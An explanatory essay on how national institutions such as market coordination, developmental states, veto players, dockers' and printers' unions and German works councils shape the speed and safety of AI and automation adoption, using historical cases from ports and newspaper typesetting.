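# How national institutions shape the speed and safety of AI deployment

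## Three kinds of national economy, and what speed and safety mean

Deploying AI means putting it to use in a firm, a public service or a product, as distinct from building the most capable model. A bank deploys AI when it uses a language model to help run its help desk, and a city does so when it allows driverless taxis on its streets. Rich countries can buy much the same software, but they adopt it at different rates and under different checks. One family of explanations is based on national institutions, meaning the laws, organisations and settled habits that determine how easily a firm can dismiss staff, what say workers have over new machines, where investment money comes from, and how many people must agree before a law changes.

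Political economists were sorting countries by these institutions decades before generative AI, software that produces text, code or pictures on request. Their work describes three types of economy. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, firms coordinate mainly through markets. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Sweden, they rely on lasting ties with workers, investors and one another. In a developmental state, such as postwar Japan or South Korea, the government steers private investment towards industries it has chosen.

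### The firm's five problems

*An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (Hall and Soskice, 2001) sets out the best-known version of the contrast between liberal and coordinated economies. It starts from the firm, which depends on staff who can hold back effort or leave, suppliers who can cut corners, and investors who can pull out. Hall and Soskice sort these problems into five spheres. Industrial relations covers bargaining over pay and conditions with the firm's own workforce, unions and other employers. Vocational training covers how firms find people with the right skills, and how workers decide which skills to spend years learning. Corporate governance covers raising money and reassuring the people who provide it. Relations with other firms cover suppliers, customers, shared standards and joint research. Relations with employees concern whether staff share what they know and work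 towards the firm's goals.

Firms in every capitalist economy use markets and managerial hierarchies to handle these problems, and firms in liberal economies use little else. Firms in coordinated economies also draw on employers' associations, strong unions, cross-shareholdings and laws that help them share information, monitor one another and punish cheating. Hall and Soskice use the United States as their example of a liberal economy and Germany as their example of a coordinated one.

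German unions and employers' associations negotiate wages for a whole industry, usually following a lead agreement in engineering. A skilled fitter therefore earns much the same at every firm in the industry, and rivals have trouble luring her away. American firms mostly negotiate pay with each worker separately, so a rival can hire the fitter away by offering more.

That difference also affects training. Firms have a reason not to offer apprenticeships, since they can hire people their competitors trained. German associations and unions limit the problem by supervising a publicly subsidised apprenticeship system, pressing large firms to take part, and agreeing on skill categories for each industry. American firms have no such protection, so they leave most vocational training to schools and colleges, which teach general skills. This suits workers who expect to change employers often, but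 it leaves some firms short of specialists.

American and German investors have different information about companies. American shareholders rely on published accounts, so they judge a company by its current profit, and managers who disappoint them face a falling share price and perhaps a hostile takeover. German firms belong to networks of suppliers, part-owners and industry associations, through which potential funders can learn how a company is really doing. Hall and Soskice call the money these funders provide "patient capital", because access to it does not depend on this year's earnings.

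Technology also spreads between companies in different ways. In the United States it spreads when engineers change jobs or when one firm buys a licence from another, and the winners of market competition tend to set the standards. Until 1984, American companies that collaborated closely on research risked paying triple damages under antitrust law, and Hall and Soskice cite an estimate that joint projects account for only 1 to 7 per cent of private research spending. In Germany, industry associations set common standards, firms pay for research together, and courts accept open-ended contracts between companies as long as the parties base them on the association's standards.

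An American chief executive can generally hire, fire and reorganise alone, while a German one needs the agreement of a supervisory board that includes employee representatives. A works council, elected by a workplace's employees, also has considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions in Germany.

### Why the solutions come in sets

Hall and Soskice call two institutions complementary when the presence of one raises the returns from the other. A German firm can keep a promise of long employment in a bad year because its funders do not panic. Workers who trust that promise will learn skills that only their firm or industry can use. Because workers across the industry learn from a common syllabus, firms can more easily agree on standards and work together, and that cooperation supports the networks through which funders monitor them. American institutions are complementary too.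 A company under pressure from shareholders can cut staff quickly, so workers invest in skills they can take elsewhere, and their movement between firms spreads new techniques.

Hall and Soskice draw some of their evidence from how firms respond to exchange rates. When a rising currency makes exports more expensive, British firms tend to pass the increase on to foreign customers, protecting their profits but losing sales. German firms hold their prices and accept lower profits to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice argue that the British firm must protect its profits to keep its investors but can lay off workers if sales fall, while the German firm can keep its investors when profits fall but cannot easily lay off workers.

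Suppose two insurers, one in London and one in Munich, buy the same AI system for handling claims. The London firm can shrink its claims department and hire people who know the new software, and its shareholders will probably expect it to. The Munich firm needs its works council's support, has paid for years of in-house training that it would rather not waste, and has investors who can wait. The theory implies a quicker, rougher change in London and a slower one in Munich that makes more use of what the existing staff know. It was not written with AI in mind, however, and evidence is needed to show whether firms behave this way.

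Complementarity also complicates reform. If the parts work only together, a government that copies German works councils without German finance may get the delay without the cooperation. Hall and Gingerich tested the idea in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy* by building indices of coordination for rich OECD countries, and found faster growth where a country's institutions matched. The political economist Mark Blyth objects that many southern European countries with mixed institutions have not done worse than the United States, and that American unemployment looks low partly because the country imprisons so many people. The claim that institutions cluster is therefore better supported than the claim that mixtures perform badly.

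Hall and Soskice find that countries tend to cluster into two groups, one with large stock markets and little protection against dismissal, and the other with small stock markets and strong protection. They class six large economies as liberal (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten as coordinated (Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria). France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey fit neither group well. The two categories are ideal types at opposite ends of a spectrum, and neither performs better overall. Growth from 1974 to 1984 averaged 2.5 per cent a year in the liberal group and 2.4 per cent in the coordinated one, though the liberal countries pulled ahead after 1985. The theory also predicts that liberal economies excel at radical innovation and coordinated ones at steady improvement,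 but some critics think the United States alone accounts for this pattern.

### The developmental state, and how far China fits it

Governments are in the background of this theory, but they are central to the work of the political scientist Chalmers Johnson. *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson 1982) is about the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which Japan set up in 1949 and which Johnson considers indispensable to any explanation of the country's postwar growth. Since all states intervene in their economies, Johnson thinks the purpose of intervention matters far more than the amount. A regulatory state such as the United States maintains the rules of competition without trying to determine the outcome, while a developmental state decides which industries the country ought to have. Johnson separates both from the Soviet model, in which planners treated state ownership as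 a good in itself.

The ministry's methods show how a government can direct firms it does not own. Under a 1949 law, the Japanese state collected and rationed all foreign currency. Companies needed an allocation to import restricted goods, which the ministry granted firm by firm and tied to a company's exports or its spending on new equipment. The Japan Development Bank, which the government founded in 1951, made more long-term loans in the 1950s than all the private banks together. Tax law let firms in favoured industries write off half the value of new machinery in the year they installed it. These policies made it profitable to build steel mills without the government ordering any firm to do so.

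In *Political institutions and economic performance*, Johnson later extended the model to South Korea and Taiwan and stressed that intervention has to conform to the market. Officials set goals and alter incentives, private owners pursue profit, and officials see the results in sales, costs and tax receipts. Entrepreneurs can also develop industries that no planner had in mind, and Johnson's example is the East Asian wig industry. Between 1962 and 1980, South Korea's national product rose from $12.7 billion to $57.4 billion in constant prices. Johnson also thinks that such systems need political stability, which in Japan meant decades of one-party rule and in South Korea much harsher rule.

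Scholars have long disputed how much of the growth the officials caused. Milton and Rose Friedman credited private markets for the success of Japan and its neighbours. Hall and Soskice, who class Japan as a coordinated market economy, also have doubts about the officials' role. In their account, Japanese companies cooperate through *keiretsu*, families of companies that cut across industries. The ministry's attempts to organise joint research within a single industry had very limited success because companies kept serious research in their own laboratories. Japan can be both "coordinated" and "developmental", since the first term describes how firms deal with one another and the second describes what the state tries to do.

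China is harder to classify. Its officials constantly cite the Japan and South Korea of the 1960s as role models, according to the opening chapter of *Manipulating Globalization*, a study of Chinese industrial policy, and some scholars hold that China had become a developmental state by the mid-1990s. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023), in *The State and Capitalism in China*, acknowledge the resemblance (a latecomer's hurry to catch up, industrial policy, growth above all) but reject the label. China had no single ministry in charge, and local governments drove development, each with strong reasons to pursue its own investment and growth. The state also kept ownership of the largest firms and gave them cheap loans from state banks, while more profitable private companies struggled to borrow. Japan and South Korea, by contrast, had steered credit towards their most productive firms. Foreign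 investment and a vast home market brought China far more competition than the earlier developmental states had allowed. China's bureaucracy also answers to a Leninist party, whereas the East Asian model developed in opposition to communism.

Pearson and colleagues argue that since the late 2000s the Chinese Communist Party's priorities have moved from growth towards managing risk and securing its own leadership, an arrangement they call "party-state capitalism". This has affected large technology companies most, while small and medium-sized firms remain meaningfully private. The disagreement over whether China is a developmental state is about how to define the term. China mostly fits a definition based on tools such as subsidies, targets and protection, but not one based on who holds those tools and what they want. The second definition seems more useful for AI, because a ministry that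 wants growth and a party that fears losing control will treat a powerful new technology differently.

### Veto players

The three types don't describe how easily a country can pass a law. Political scientists analyze this using veto players, the actors whose agreement is needed to change a law or policy. A federal statute in the United States needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president's veto. In Britain, a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass most bills, and the House of Lords can do little more than delay them. Both countries are liberal market economies, so a country's type does not determine its number of veto players. Formal models consider that number together with how far the players disagree. The effect of veto players on AI depends on the default rule, meaning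 what is allowed until they agree to change it.

### What counts as fast, and what counts as safe

Descriptions of countries as "ahead" or "cautious" on AI tend to mix several things together. *Artificial Intelligence: Promises, Perils and Political Economy*, a review of the political science literature, calls "conceptual imprecision" a central weakness of the field.

Speed can mean three things. The first is how soon a country's developers build frontier systems, which depends on a small number of researchers and very large investments. The second is how soon anyone puts a new kind of system into service, perhaps in one hospital or on the streets of one city. This may take only one willing firm and one permission. The third is how soon use spreads across the whole economy, which depends on thousands of ordinary employers each deciding that a system is worth buying and then working out what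 to do with it. The usual measure of this spread is the adoption rate, the share of workers or firms that report using a technology, which varies with the question they are asked.

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that the United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st in adoption, partly because use varies so much between places, with a marked gap between urban and rural counties. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI. By the second quarter the share had reached 33.0 per cent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's September release. Singapore's share was 64.3 per cent and South Korea's was 40.6 per cent. Trade press headlines such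 as MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) described American adoption as stalled, but only the country's rank was unchanged, while its share of users rose.

Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's population, and its coverage of parts of China is thin, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure includes anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as an engineer who relies on it all day. It captures little of what firms do. Still, the 31-point gap between Singapore and the United States is too large for method alone to explain.

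Soskice (2023), in *Rethinking varieties of capitalism and growth theory in the ICT era* (information and communication technologies), offers one explanation of the split. He now treats the advanced economies as one interacting system in which the United States drives radical innovation, thanks to its research universities, its risk-taking venture capital, and political and legal systems that are decentralised and open to business. If he is right, other countries can be quick to use what Americans build, but Hall and Soskice's typology does not predict which ones will be. In the second quarter of 2026, Ireland (which they class as liberal), France (ambiguous) and Norway (coordinated) were all close to 50 per cent, while Japan, also coordinated, was at 24.7 per cent.

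Safety divides in a similar way. Worker protection concerns people whose jobs a system changes, and covers dismissal, surveillance and the pace of work. It relies on unions, works councils and labour law. Product and public safety concerns patients, passengers, customers and bystanders. A government can require firms to test a system or obtain permission before selling it, or it can rely on liability after harm, through lawsuits, fines and recalls. Control of the most capable models concerns whether developers and governments can prevent serious damage from misuse or from the systems' own unintended behaviour. It involves a handful of companies and can matter before deployment, since a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

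A country may do well on one of these and badly on another, and they can conflict. A driverless bus that hits fewer pedestrians still puts a driver out of work. A German works council may have power over a camera system on the factory floor but none over a model that a company in California is training. Slow adoption across the economy also doesn't prove that a country is cautious about the most capable models, since the United States builds them faster than it adopts them.

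We cannot tell from the typology which institution governs which kind of speed and which kind of safety. When unions can stop a machine from being introduced, do they block it or bargain over the terms? Do established rights for workers delay AI, or make people more willing to accept it? Why do firms in some countries adopt AI sooner, and how much can a state speed up adoption with subsidies and targets? Does deployment wait or go ahead while lawmakers disagree? Is the public better off under approval before use or liability after harm? If governments come to believe that they are racing a rival power, how much of the difference between national systems will remain?

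## Ports and print shops: how unions able to stop a machine set its terms

Dockers and newspaper printers could hurt their employers within a day by stopping work, because a waiting ship costs its owner money every hour and almost nobody buys yesterday's newspaper. Few other workers had this power. When shipping containers, automated cranes and computer typesetting arrived, the dockers' and printers' unions were often strong enough to block the new equipment. Most accepted it in return for concessions, which varied widely between countries and sometimes within the same country.

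### The price of consent

Suppose a machine is worth 100 to an employer, after the cost of buying it, and costs the workers 60 in lost pay and jobs. Any payment to the workers between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off than they would be without the machine. A single union that represents everyone affected might ask for 80, and the employer would accept and keep 20.

Suppose the same workers belong to three unions, each of which would lose 20 from the machine and can stop the work on its own. If each asks for 40, the total is 120 and the employer won't install the machine. The unions then get nothing, although a deal would have left everyone better off.

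Asking for 40 can be each union's best choice when only the employer knows what the machine is worth. Suppose the unions know that its value lies between 60 and 140, with every figure equally likely. A single union does best by asking for 100, which the employer accepts half the time. Now suppose there are three unions, each of which loses 20 if the machine is adopted, and two of them ask for 80 between them. If the third asks for *d*, its expected gain is (*d* − 20) × (60 − *d*) / 80, which is largest when *d* is 40. Each union ignores the losses that its demand imposes on the other two, so all three ask for 40, and the employer accepts the total of 120 only a quarter of the time. The three unions' combined expected gain is 15, compared with 20 for a single union, so the split hurts the workers as well as the employer.

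The employer can also fight the union. Suppose a fight costs 50 in lost output, security and new staff, and gives an 80 per cent chance of installing the machine without paying anyone. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30, so the employer will fight a union that asks for 80 but settle with one that asks for less than 70. If the cost of the fight falls to 30, fighting is worth 50 and the employer will pay at most 50. That is less than the workers lose, so no price suits both sides. Anything that makes strikes easier to defeat, such as a new picketing law or equipment that outsiders can run, gives an employer more reason to try to break the union.

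The terms also depend on which workers the union covers. A union that bargains for one port risks losing ships to other ports. A craft union covers only the workers whose skill the machine replaces, so it tends to want guarantees for its current members. It often works beside other crafts that can also halt production. A union for a whole coast or industry can impose the same terms on every competitor, and some of its members may end up running the new equipment.

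Both sides also need some assurance that the deal will last. Once an employer has bought cranes it cannot resell, the union can ask for more, a risk economists call hold-up. The employer can also go back on its promises after workers have given up their old rules.

### What dockers sold when containers came

Before containers, gangs of dockers moved cargo piece by piece, under rules that set how many men a job needed and how much they could lift at once. On the US West Coast, one union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), bargained for every port with one employers' body, the Pacific Maritime Association. In October 1960 the union agreed to give up the rules in exchange for money.

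In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union accepted that employers could change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". It gave up limits on load sizes wherever the method of work had changed, and rules requiring the same cargo to be handled more than once on the dock. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, employers could set the number and continue work while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. The union kept a minimum gang of eight for general cargo, its members' exclusive claim to the dock work, and a ban on "speed up", defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker.

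In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed a set number of paid hours a week and provided other benefits. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only when new methods reduced their work, not when trade fell. If the money ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion. Any stoppage that broke the agreement would cut the employers' contributions by up to $13,650 a day, nearly the fund's whole daily cost, which protected the employers against hold-up.

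FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, puts the industry's savings over the contract at about $200 million, so the fund cost employers roughly one dollar for every seven they saved. Workers also got higher wages and better pensions, but employers still seem to have paid little for what they gained. According to the same history, the union settled because its leaders thought they could resist new methods only for so long before a showdown, and they had few allies in the wider labour movement or in government. Trade grew quickly in the 1960s, and few men needed the guarantee. The coast's dockers struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972, after containers had begun to take much more of their work.

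On the East and Gulf Coasts, a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), got a levy instead of a fund. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a royalty of one dollar per ton on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack. The employers added a second dollar in 1971, which now pays for health care, and a third in 1977. All three are in the current contract published by USMX, the employers' alliance. Revenue from the levy grows with the traffic that replaced the dockers' work, whereas the West Coast employers paid fixed sums under the 1960 agreement and a second one that ran from 1966 to 1971.

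The state protected British dockers through the National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947 and put hiring and dismissal in most large ports under boards with equal numbers of employers and union representatives. An employer could not dismiss a registered docker without the board's agreement, and after a national strike in 1972 registered dockers effectively had jobs for life. Disputes over who would handle containers were frequent. A union ban kept container ships away from a new berth at Tilbury, near London, until 1970, and some of the traffic went to Antwerp. Felixstowe, a small port outside the scheme, grew into the country's largest container port. The number of registered dockers fell from more than 60,000 in the mid-1960s to about 9,400 in 1989, mostly through voluntary severance. Parliament abolished the scheme that year despite a national strike, and dockers who lost their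 jobs received up to £35,000.

### Automated cranes

The first automated container terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993, according to *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023). It classes a terminal as semi-automated if machines stack containers in the yard, and as fully automated if driverless vehicles also carry them there from the quay. It counts 63 automated terminals at the end of 2021, 18 of them fully automated, out of about 1,300 container terminals worldwide.

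Rotterdam's dockers accepted the early automated terminals more readily than the later ones. In 2013 they took industrial action for several weeks at APM Terminals' sites before the two sides compromised and a new terminal with remotely controlled quay cranes could open. After a one-day strike over automation in January 2016, the union won a promise of no forced redundancies in the container sector until mid-2020. The dockers delayed the cranes and won time for older colleagues to leave, but they did not stop the automation.

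Qingdao, in northern China, opened a fully automated terminal in 2017. Chinese media reported that nine people in a control room could do work that had needed about 60. China allows only one union federation, led by the Communist Party, and does not protect a right to strike, so dockers could not demand terms in return for accepting the machines. Because the terminal was new, most of the jobs it saved had never been filled. Low pay doesn't rule out automation. Knatz and colleagues note that Chinese terminals lose workers quickly, and that machines let them avoid training people who will soon leave.

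The ILWU has accepted that West Coast employers have a right to automate, though it has resisted particular projects, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated. The effect on jobs is disputed. Nacht and Henry (2022), commissioned by the employers, found that automation at the two ports had added work. The Economic Roundtable, a research group commissioned by the union, concluded that two automated terminals had eliminated nearly 5 per cent of about 13,000 jobs, according to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain. An ILWU official told gCaptain, a shipping news site, that the automated terminals took their extra cargo from other terminals. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because an automated terminal can gain hours while the port as a whole employs fewer people than it otherwise would have, and a rise in traffic can hide the loss. Nacht and Henry's figures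 run to 2021, when the ports were handling record volumes.

On the East and Gulf Coasts, the ILA struck for three days in October 2024. Fortune (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* put it at 20,000. The strike won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, and left automation for later talks. President Biden declined to use his legal power to suspend the strike, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the union, so neither gave employers reason to expect an easy fight.

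The contract that followed runs to 30 September 2030. Employers may not open a fully automated terminal or use fully automated cargo equipment, which the parties define as "devoid of human interaction", and they may not use remotely operated cranes to load or unload ships. They also may not use artificial intelligence for clerical work, which includes checking containers in and out and planning where they go on a ship. An operator that breaks the rules on new technology pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withdraw its labour.

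The union has less power over lesser technology. An employer that wants a new system must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining disputes, after which an arbitrator decides. The union can delay the system and influence how many people work with it, but can't veto it. Employers must finish this procedure before they buy the equipment, so they don't have to bargain over cranes they have already paid for.

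A lot of money depends on the contract's details about yard cranes. Dockers at the Port of Virginia and at Bayonne, New Jersey, have worked rail-mounted cranes from an office since 2014, and one person can run several, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). The new contract requires at least one operator for each newly installed crane while trucks and ships are being served at the same time, so the employer loses much of the labor saving. Labor Notes reported in January 2025, before the text was public, that employers would also add a job for each crane already in use, but the published contract does not change staffing for those cranes.

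### What automation is worth to a port

The value of port automation to the employer is uncertain, unlike the machine's value in the bargaining example, which was given. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. According to Freight News, the study's explanation was that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size matter more. Respondents to a 2017 industry survey by the consultancy McKinsey thought automated ports were safer and more predictable but generally less productive. Some automated ports had a return on capital up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8 per cent.

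Individual terminals have had similar trouble. Knatz and colleagues report that the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles at first managed 20 crane moves an hour instead of the planned 27, because it had too few vehicles to take containers away from the quay. APM Terminals acknowledged that its newest Rotterdam terminal was less productive than its older conventional one, and blamed a site too small for the volumes that automation needs. Chinese media have reported record rates of around 60 moves an hour at Qingdao, but a record is weak evidence of the terminal's usual rate.

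Most of this evidence comes from managers' opinions, because terminals keep their performance data confidential. Knatz and colleagues surveyed the operators of 32 automated terminals and found that most got the benefits they expected, although 38 per cent had slightly overestimated the savings per container. Automation may be worthwhile for its steadiness and denser stacking, even when each crane is slower. Operators who had spent large sums on a terminal may also have been inclined to rate it favourably.

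The evidence on safety is more favourable, though thin. Of the 32 operators, 19 gave increased safety the highest possible score as a benefit, and only one reported no safety benefit. Fencing off the machines prevents them from hitting people. One operator told the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that its terminal had gone from two or three injuries a month to none in the months since it installed automated yard cranes (*Port Infrastructure*, 2024). Workers still have to secure containers aboard ship, which is one of the main sources of accidents.

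Terminals that mix people and machines may be more dangerous. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025), a global union body, attributes three deaths at the port of Auckland to the pressure that a failed automation project put on dockworkers. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) found broad agreement among terminal operators and labour representatives that automation could bring immediate safety risks and more surveillance. It found no unequivocal evidence that automated equipment is safer, cheaper or more productive. The case that automation improves safety is strongest where a terminal keeps people and machines fully apart, which is also where automation eliminates the most jobs.

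### Typesetters and the computer

Newspaper typesetters worked at Linotype machines, which cast lines of type in hot metal from a keyboard. Computers could skip that step, and eventually print what a journalist had typed. In New York, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union had kept computers out for a decade. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, a history of the trade's work rules, reports that after a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963, the publishers bargained away their right to new forms of automation in 1965. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported, the union asked for half the savings in wages and the publisher gave up the machine. By the logic of the bargaining example, half is a reasonable demand if the saving is large, but the Post was short of money and refused to pay anything.

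The union's position weakened in May 1974, when it struck the Daily News and discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without the union's typesetters, according to History of Information, a reference site. Two months later it agreed to let the Daily News and The New York Times automate typesetting in return for effective job guarantees for 1,785 employees and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, as Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported. The Times set its last issue in hot metal on 2 July 1978.

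The publishers probably paid so much to a union that could no longer stop the presses partly because the 1965 concession still gave its consent legal value. The expense was also temporary, because the guarantees covered people who would eventually retire and the publishers could leave their posts empty. In 1974 the Washington Post gave a similar lifetime guarantee in return for the consent of a union with about 1,000 printers on the newspaper's payroll, according to the APWU (2003), the American postal workers' union. When the Post's press operators instead struck and damaged the presses in 1975, the newspaper hired replacements and broke their union.

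West Germany settled the same question for its whole printing industry at once. In early 1978 the printing union, IG Druck und Papier, struck at several newspapers, and employers responded with an industry-wide lockout. Their March agreement gave skilled typesetters first claim on computer text work for eight years, protected the pay of those who moved to other jobs, and made employers pay for retraining. It also required breaks for people who worked at screens. The typesetter's trade still shrank, but because the terms were uniform, no publisher could gain an advantage over its rivals by treating typesetters worse.

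In London, several unions shared the power to stop a newspaper, and each had local branches that could act on their own. The owners of The Times closed the paper for almost a year from December 1978 to try to force through new technology and working practices, but when it reopened, journalists still did not do the typesetting. This resembles the example of the three unions, in which an employer might be able to meet any one demand but nobody can agree to all of them.

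Rupert Murdoch, who bought The Times in 1981, chose to fight the print unions. His company secretly equipped a plant at Wapping, in east London, and recruited members of the electricians' union to run it. When the print unions struck in January 1986, he dismissed more than 5,000 workers and moved his four national papers there almost overnight. Laws that the Thatcher government had passed since 1980 made unions liable for damages if they took secondary action against firms outside the dispute, and a court seized one print union's funds. Murdoch's company sent the papers by lorry instead of rail because the rail unions might have refused to carry them. The picketing lasted about a year, and the strikers ended up with redundancy payments. Other national papers then cut their own print staff, usually by agreement, since both sides now knew how damaging a fight would be.

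### How much the type of economy explains

If the type of economy decided the outcome, liberal economies would adopt machines quickly with weak protection for workers, and coordinated ones would adopt them more slowly on negotiated terms. Some of the record fits this pattern. In West Germany, an industry-wide union negotiated an agreement with a time limit and a duty to retrain, as Hall and Soskice's account of coordinated economies would suggest. Rotterdam also ended with negotiated protection. In China, where the state leads the economy and independent unions are illegal, the equipment arrived without any visible bargain.

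The liberal economies are a poor fit because their outcomes varied widely. New York's typesetters won jobs for life, while London's lost their jobs twelve years later. Two American dockers' unions work under the same national labour law and often serve the same shipping companies, yet one accepts fully automated terminals and the other has banned them until 2030. British dockers had stronger legal protection than most workers in Europe until one Act of Parliament removed it. Coordination did not bring industrial peace either, since the German settlement followed a strike and a national lockout.

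Three conditions explain more of these results than the type of economy does: whether one union speaks for everyone affected, whether the employer can operate without the union's members, and how the law treats a strike. The type of economy still matters indirectly, because coordinated economies usually have broad unions. With so few cases, though, it is hard to tell the effect of the system from that of a determined union leader or a stubborn proprietor.

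A more basic objection is that automation depends on cargo, land and wages, and that unions make little difference. GAO compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones, including Rotterdam, Qingdao and Singapore. Nine of the foreign ports used automated yard cranes and six had remotely operated quay cranes, compared with four and none of the American ports. Port officials and industry representatives gave several reasons unrelated to unions. The foreign ports handle more cargo, and one interviewee thought a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to earn back its investment, which is more than most American ports handle. Foreign ports also move more containers directly from ship to ship, which is easier to automate. Some American operators expected to take 10 to 20 years to recover their investment, by which time the equipment might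 be worn out.

Land also matters. One American operator told GAO that it automated only because it had acquired an empty site next door, where it didn't have to rebuild a working terminal. Because the site was small and narrow, denser stacking made automation financially worthwhile. The operator worked with the union, and although each container needed fewer workers, the expansion created hundreds of jobs.

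These factors explain much about where automation happens, but not its terms. New York and New Jersey is one of the three largest container ports in the country, so volume alone cannot explain the ban on remotely operated quay cranes there. Some of the people GAO interviewed also named labour agreements as an obstacle that American ports face more than foreign ones. Knatz and colleagues found that no American terminal in their survey saved as much on labour as it had anticipated, and they suggest that wage guarantees for displaced workers may be one reason. The operators had bought the machines and then shared the gains with workers, much as the bargaining example predicts.

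Labour costs explain less of port automation than they seem to. Of the 32 operators, 18 gave safety the highest score as a reason to automate, and 13 gave lower labour costs the highest score. The neighbouring ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp are both in coordinated economies, but Rotterdam has many automated terminals and Antwerp has one semi-automated terminal. Research cited by Knatz and colleagues found no strong case that labour costs explain the difference. It pointed to Rotterdam's early start and technical expertise, and to the established skills and performance of Antwerp's dockers.

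## Works councils and other standing rights over new technology

Dockers and printers won a say over new machines by threatening to stop work, and some lost it once their employers could manage without them. German employees have a say by statute. The staff of any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, and the employer then has to deal with it whether or not anyone there belongs to a union. The council has rights to information, consultation and, on some subjects, consent. It may not call a strike, and a committee with a neutral chair decides when the two sides cannot agree.

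Employees have to set up a council themselves, and in small workplaces they rarely do. In 2015 about 41 per cent of German workers had one, according to figures cited by Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*. The share was 9 per cent in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89 per cent in those with more than 500.

### From the plan to the works agreement

Suppose the Munich insurer from the earlier example buys an AI system that reads each claim, drafts a decision for a human handler to approve, and records how long the handler takes.

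During planning, management must tell the council what the system does, what it is for and how it will affect staff, and then discuss those effects. The council can also ask for any documents it needs. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, lists fourteen sets of rights that an AI project can trigger. One comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires an employer to tell the council before putting a high-risk system into use at work. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the earliest until December 2027.

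Few works council members can assess an AI system from the vendor's marketing material alone. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert before the employer must pay for one. When the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the Act treats the expert as necessary, according to the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details of the expert's work.

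The council's strongest right concerns monitoring. An employer needs its consent to introduce technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any device objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A system meant to process claims, like the insurer's, therefore clearly qualifies if it records handling times. Most workplace software that keeps a log under each user's name probably qualifies too. The employer also needs consent for rules about staff conduct, measures to protect health, the principles by which it assesses people, and guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Covington notes that an assistant that only answers questions and summarises documents would not normally trigger the right over selection guidelines.

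The right to consent has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser, through private accounts that they paid for themselves. The employer could not see into those accounts, so the court did not consider the tool a monitoring device, and it held that guidelines on using the tool only governed how people did their work. Schulke and Papke, lawyers whose firm obtained the ruling, caution in their note *Germany* that company accounts would need a different assessment. The ruling gives employers an incentive to choose private accounts, which can avoid the council but leave the employer with the least control over its customers' data.

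If the insurer and its council cannot agree on a matter that needs consent, either side can call in a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a labour court picks the chair if they cannot agree on one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and a second is held. The committee must weigh the interests of the business and of the employees, and its award replaces the missing agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge the award in court for exceeding the committee's powers. The employer pays for all of this. The Act requires the committee to act without delay but sets no deadline. In the meantime, the council can ask a court to block the rollout or suspend a system already in use.

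The usual result is a works agreement, a written contract that binds the employer and every employee directly. The insurer's agreement might provide that the system deletes handling times after thirty days, that team leaders see only averages, and that nobody may use the data in an appraisal. Such agreements can encourage the use of a technology as well as restrict it. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, let its own staff of about 2,500 try out AI in a protected setting, then wrote binding agreements meant to encourage more use while ruling out some uses altogether.

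Suppose the insurer also decides to close a claims department. It must negotiate with the council over whether and how to do so, but the council cannot force a compromise on either question. The council can go to the conciliation committee to force a social plan, a package of severance pay and other compensation, which can make the closure expensive.

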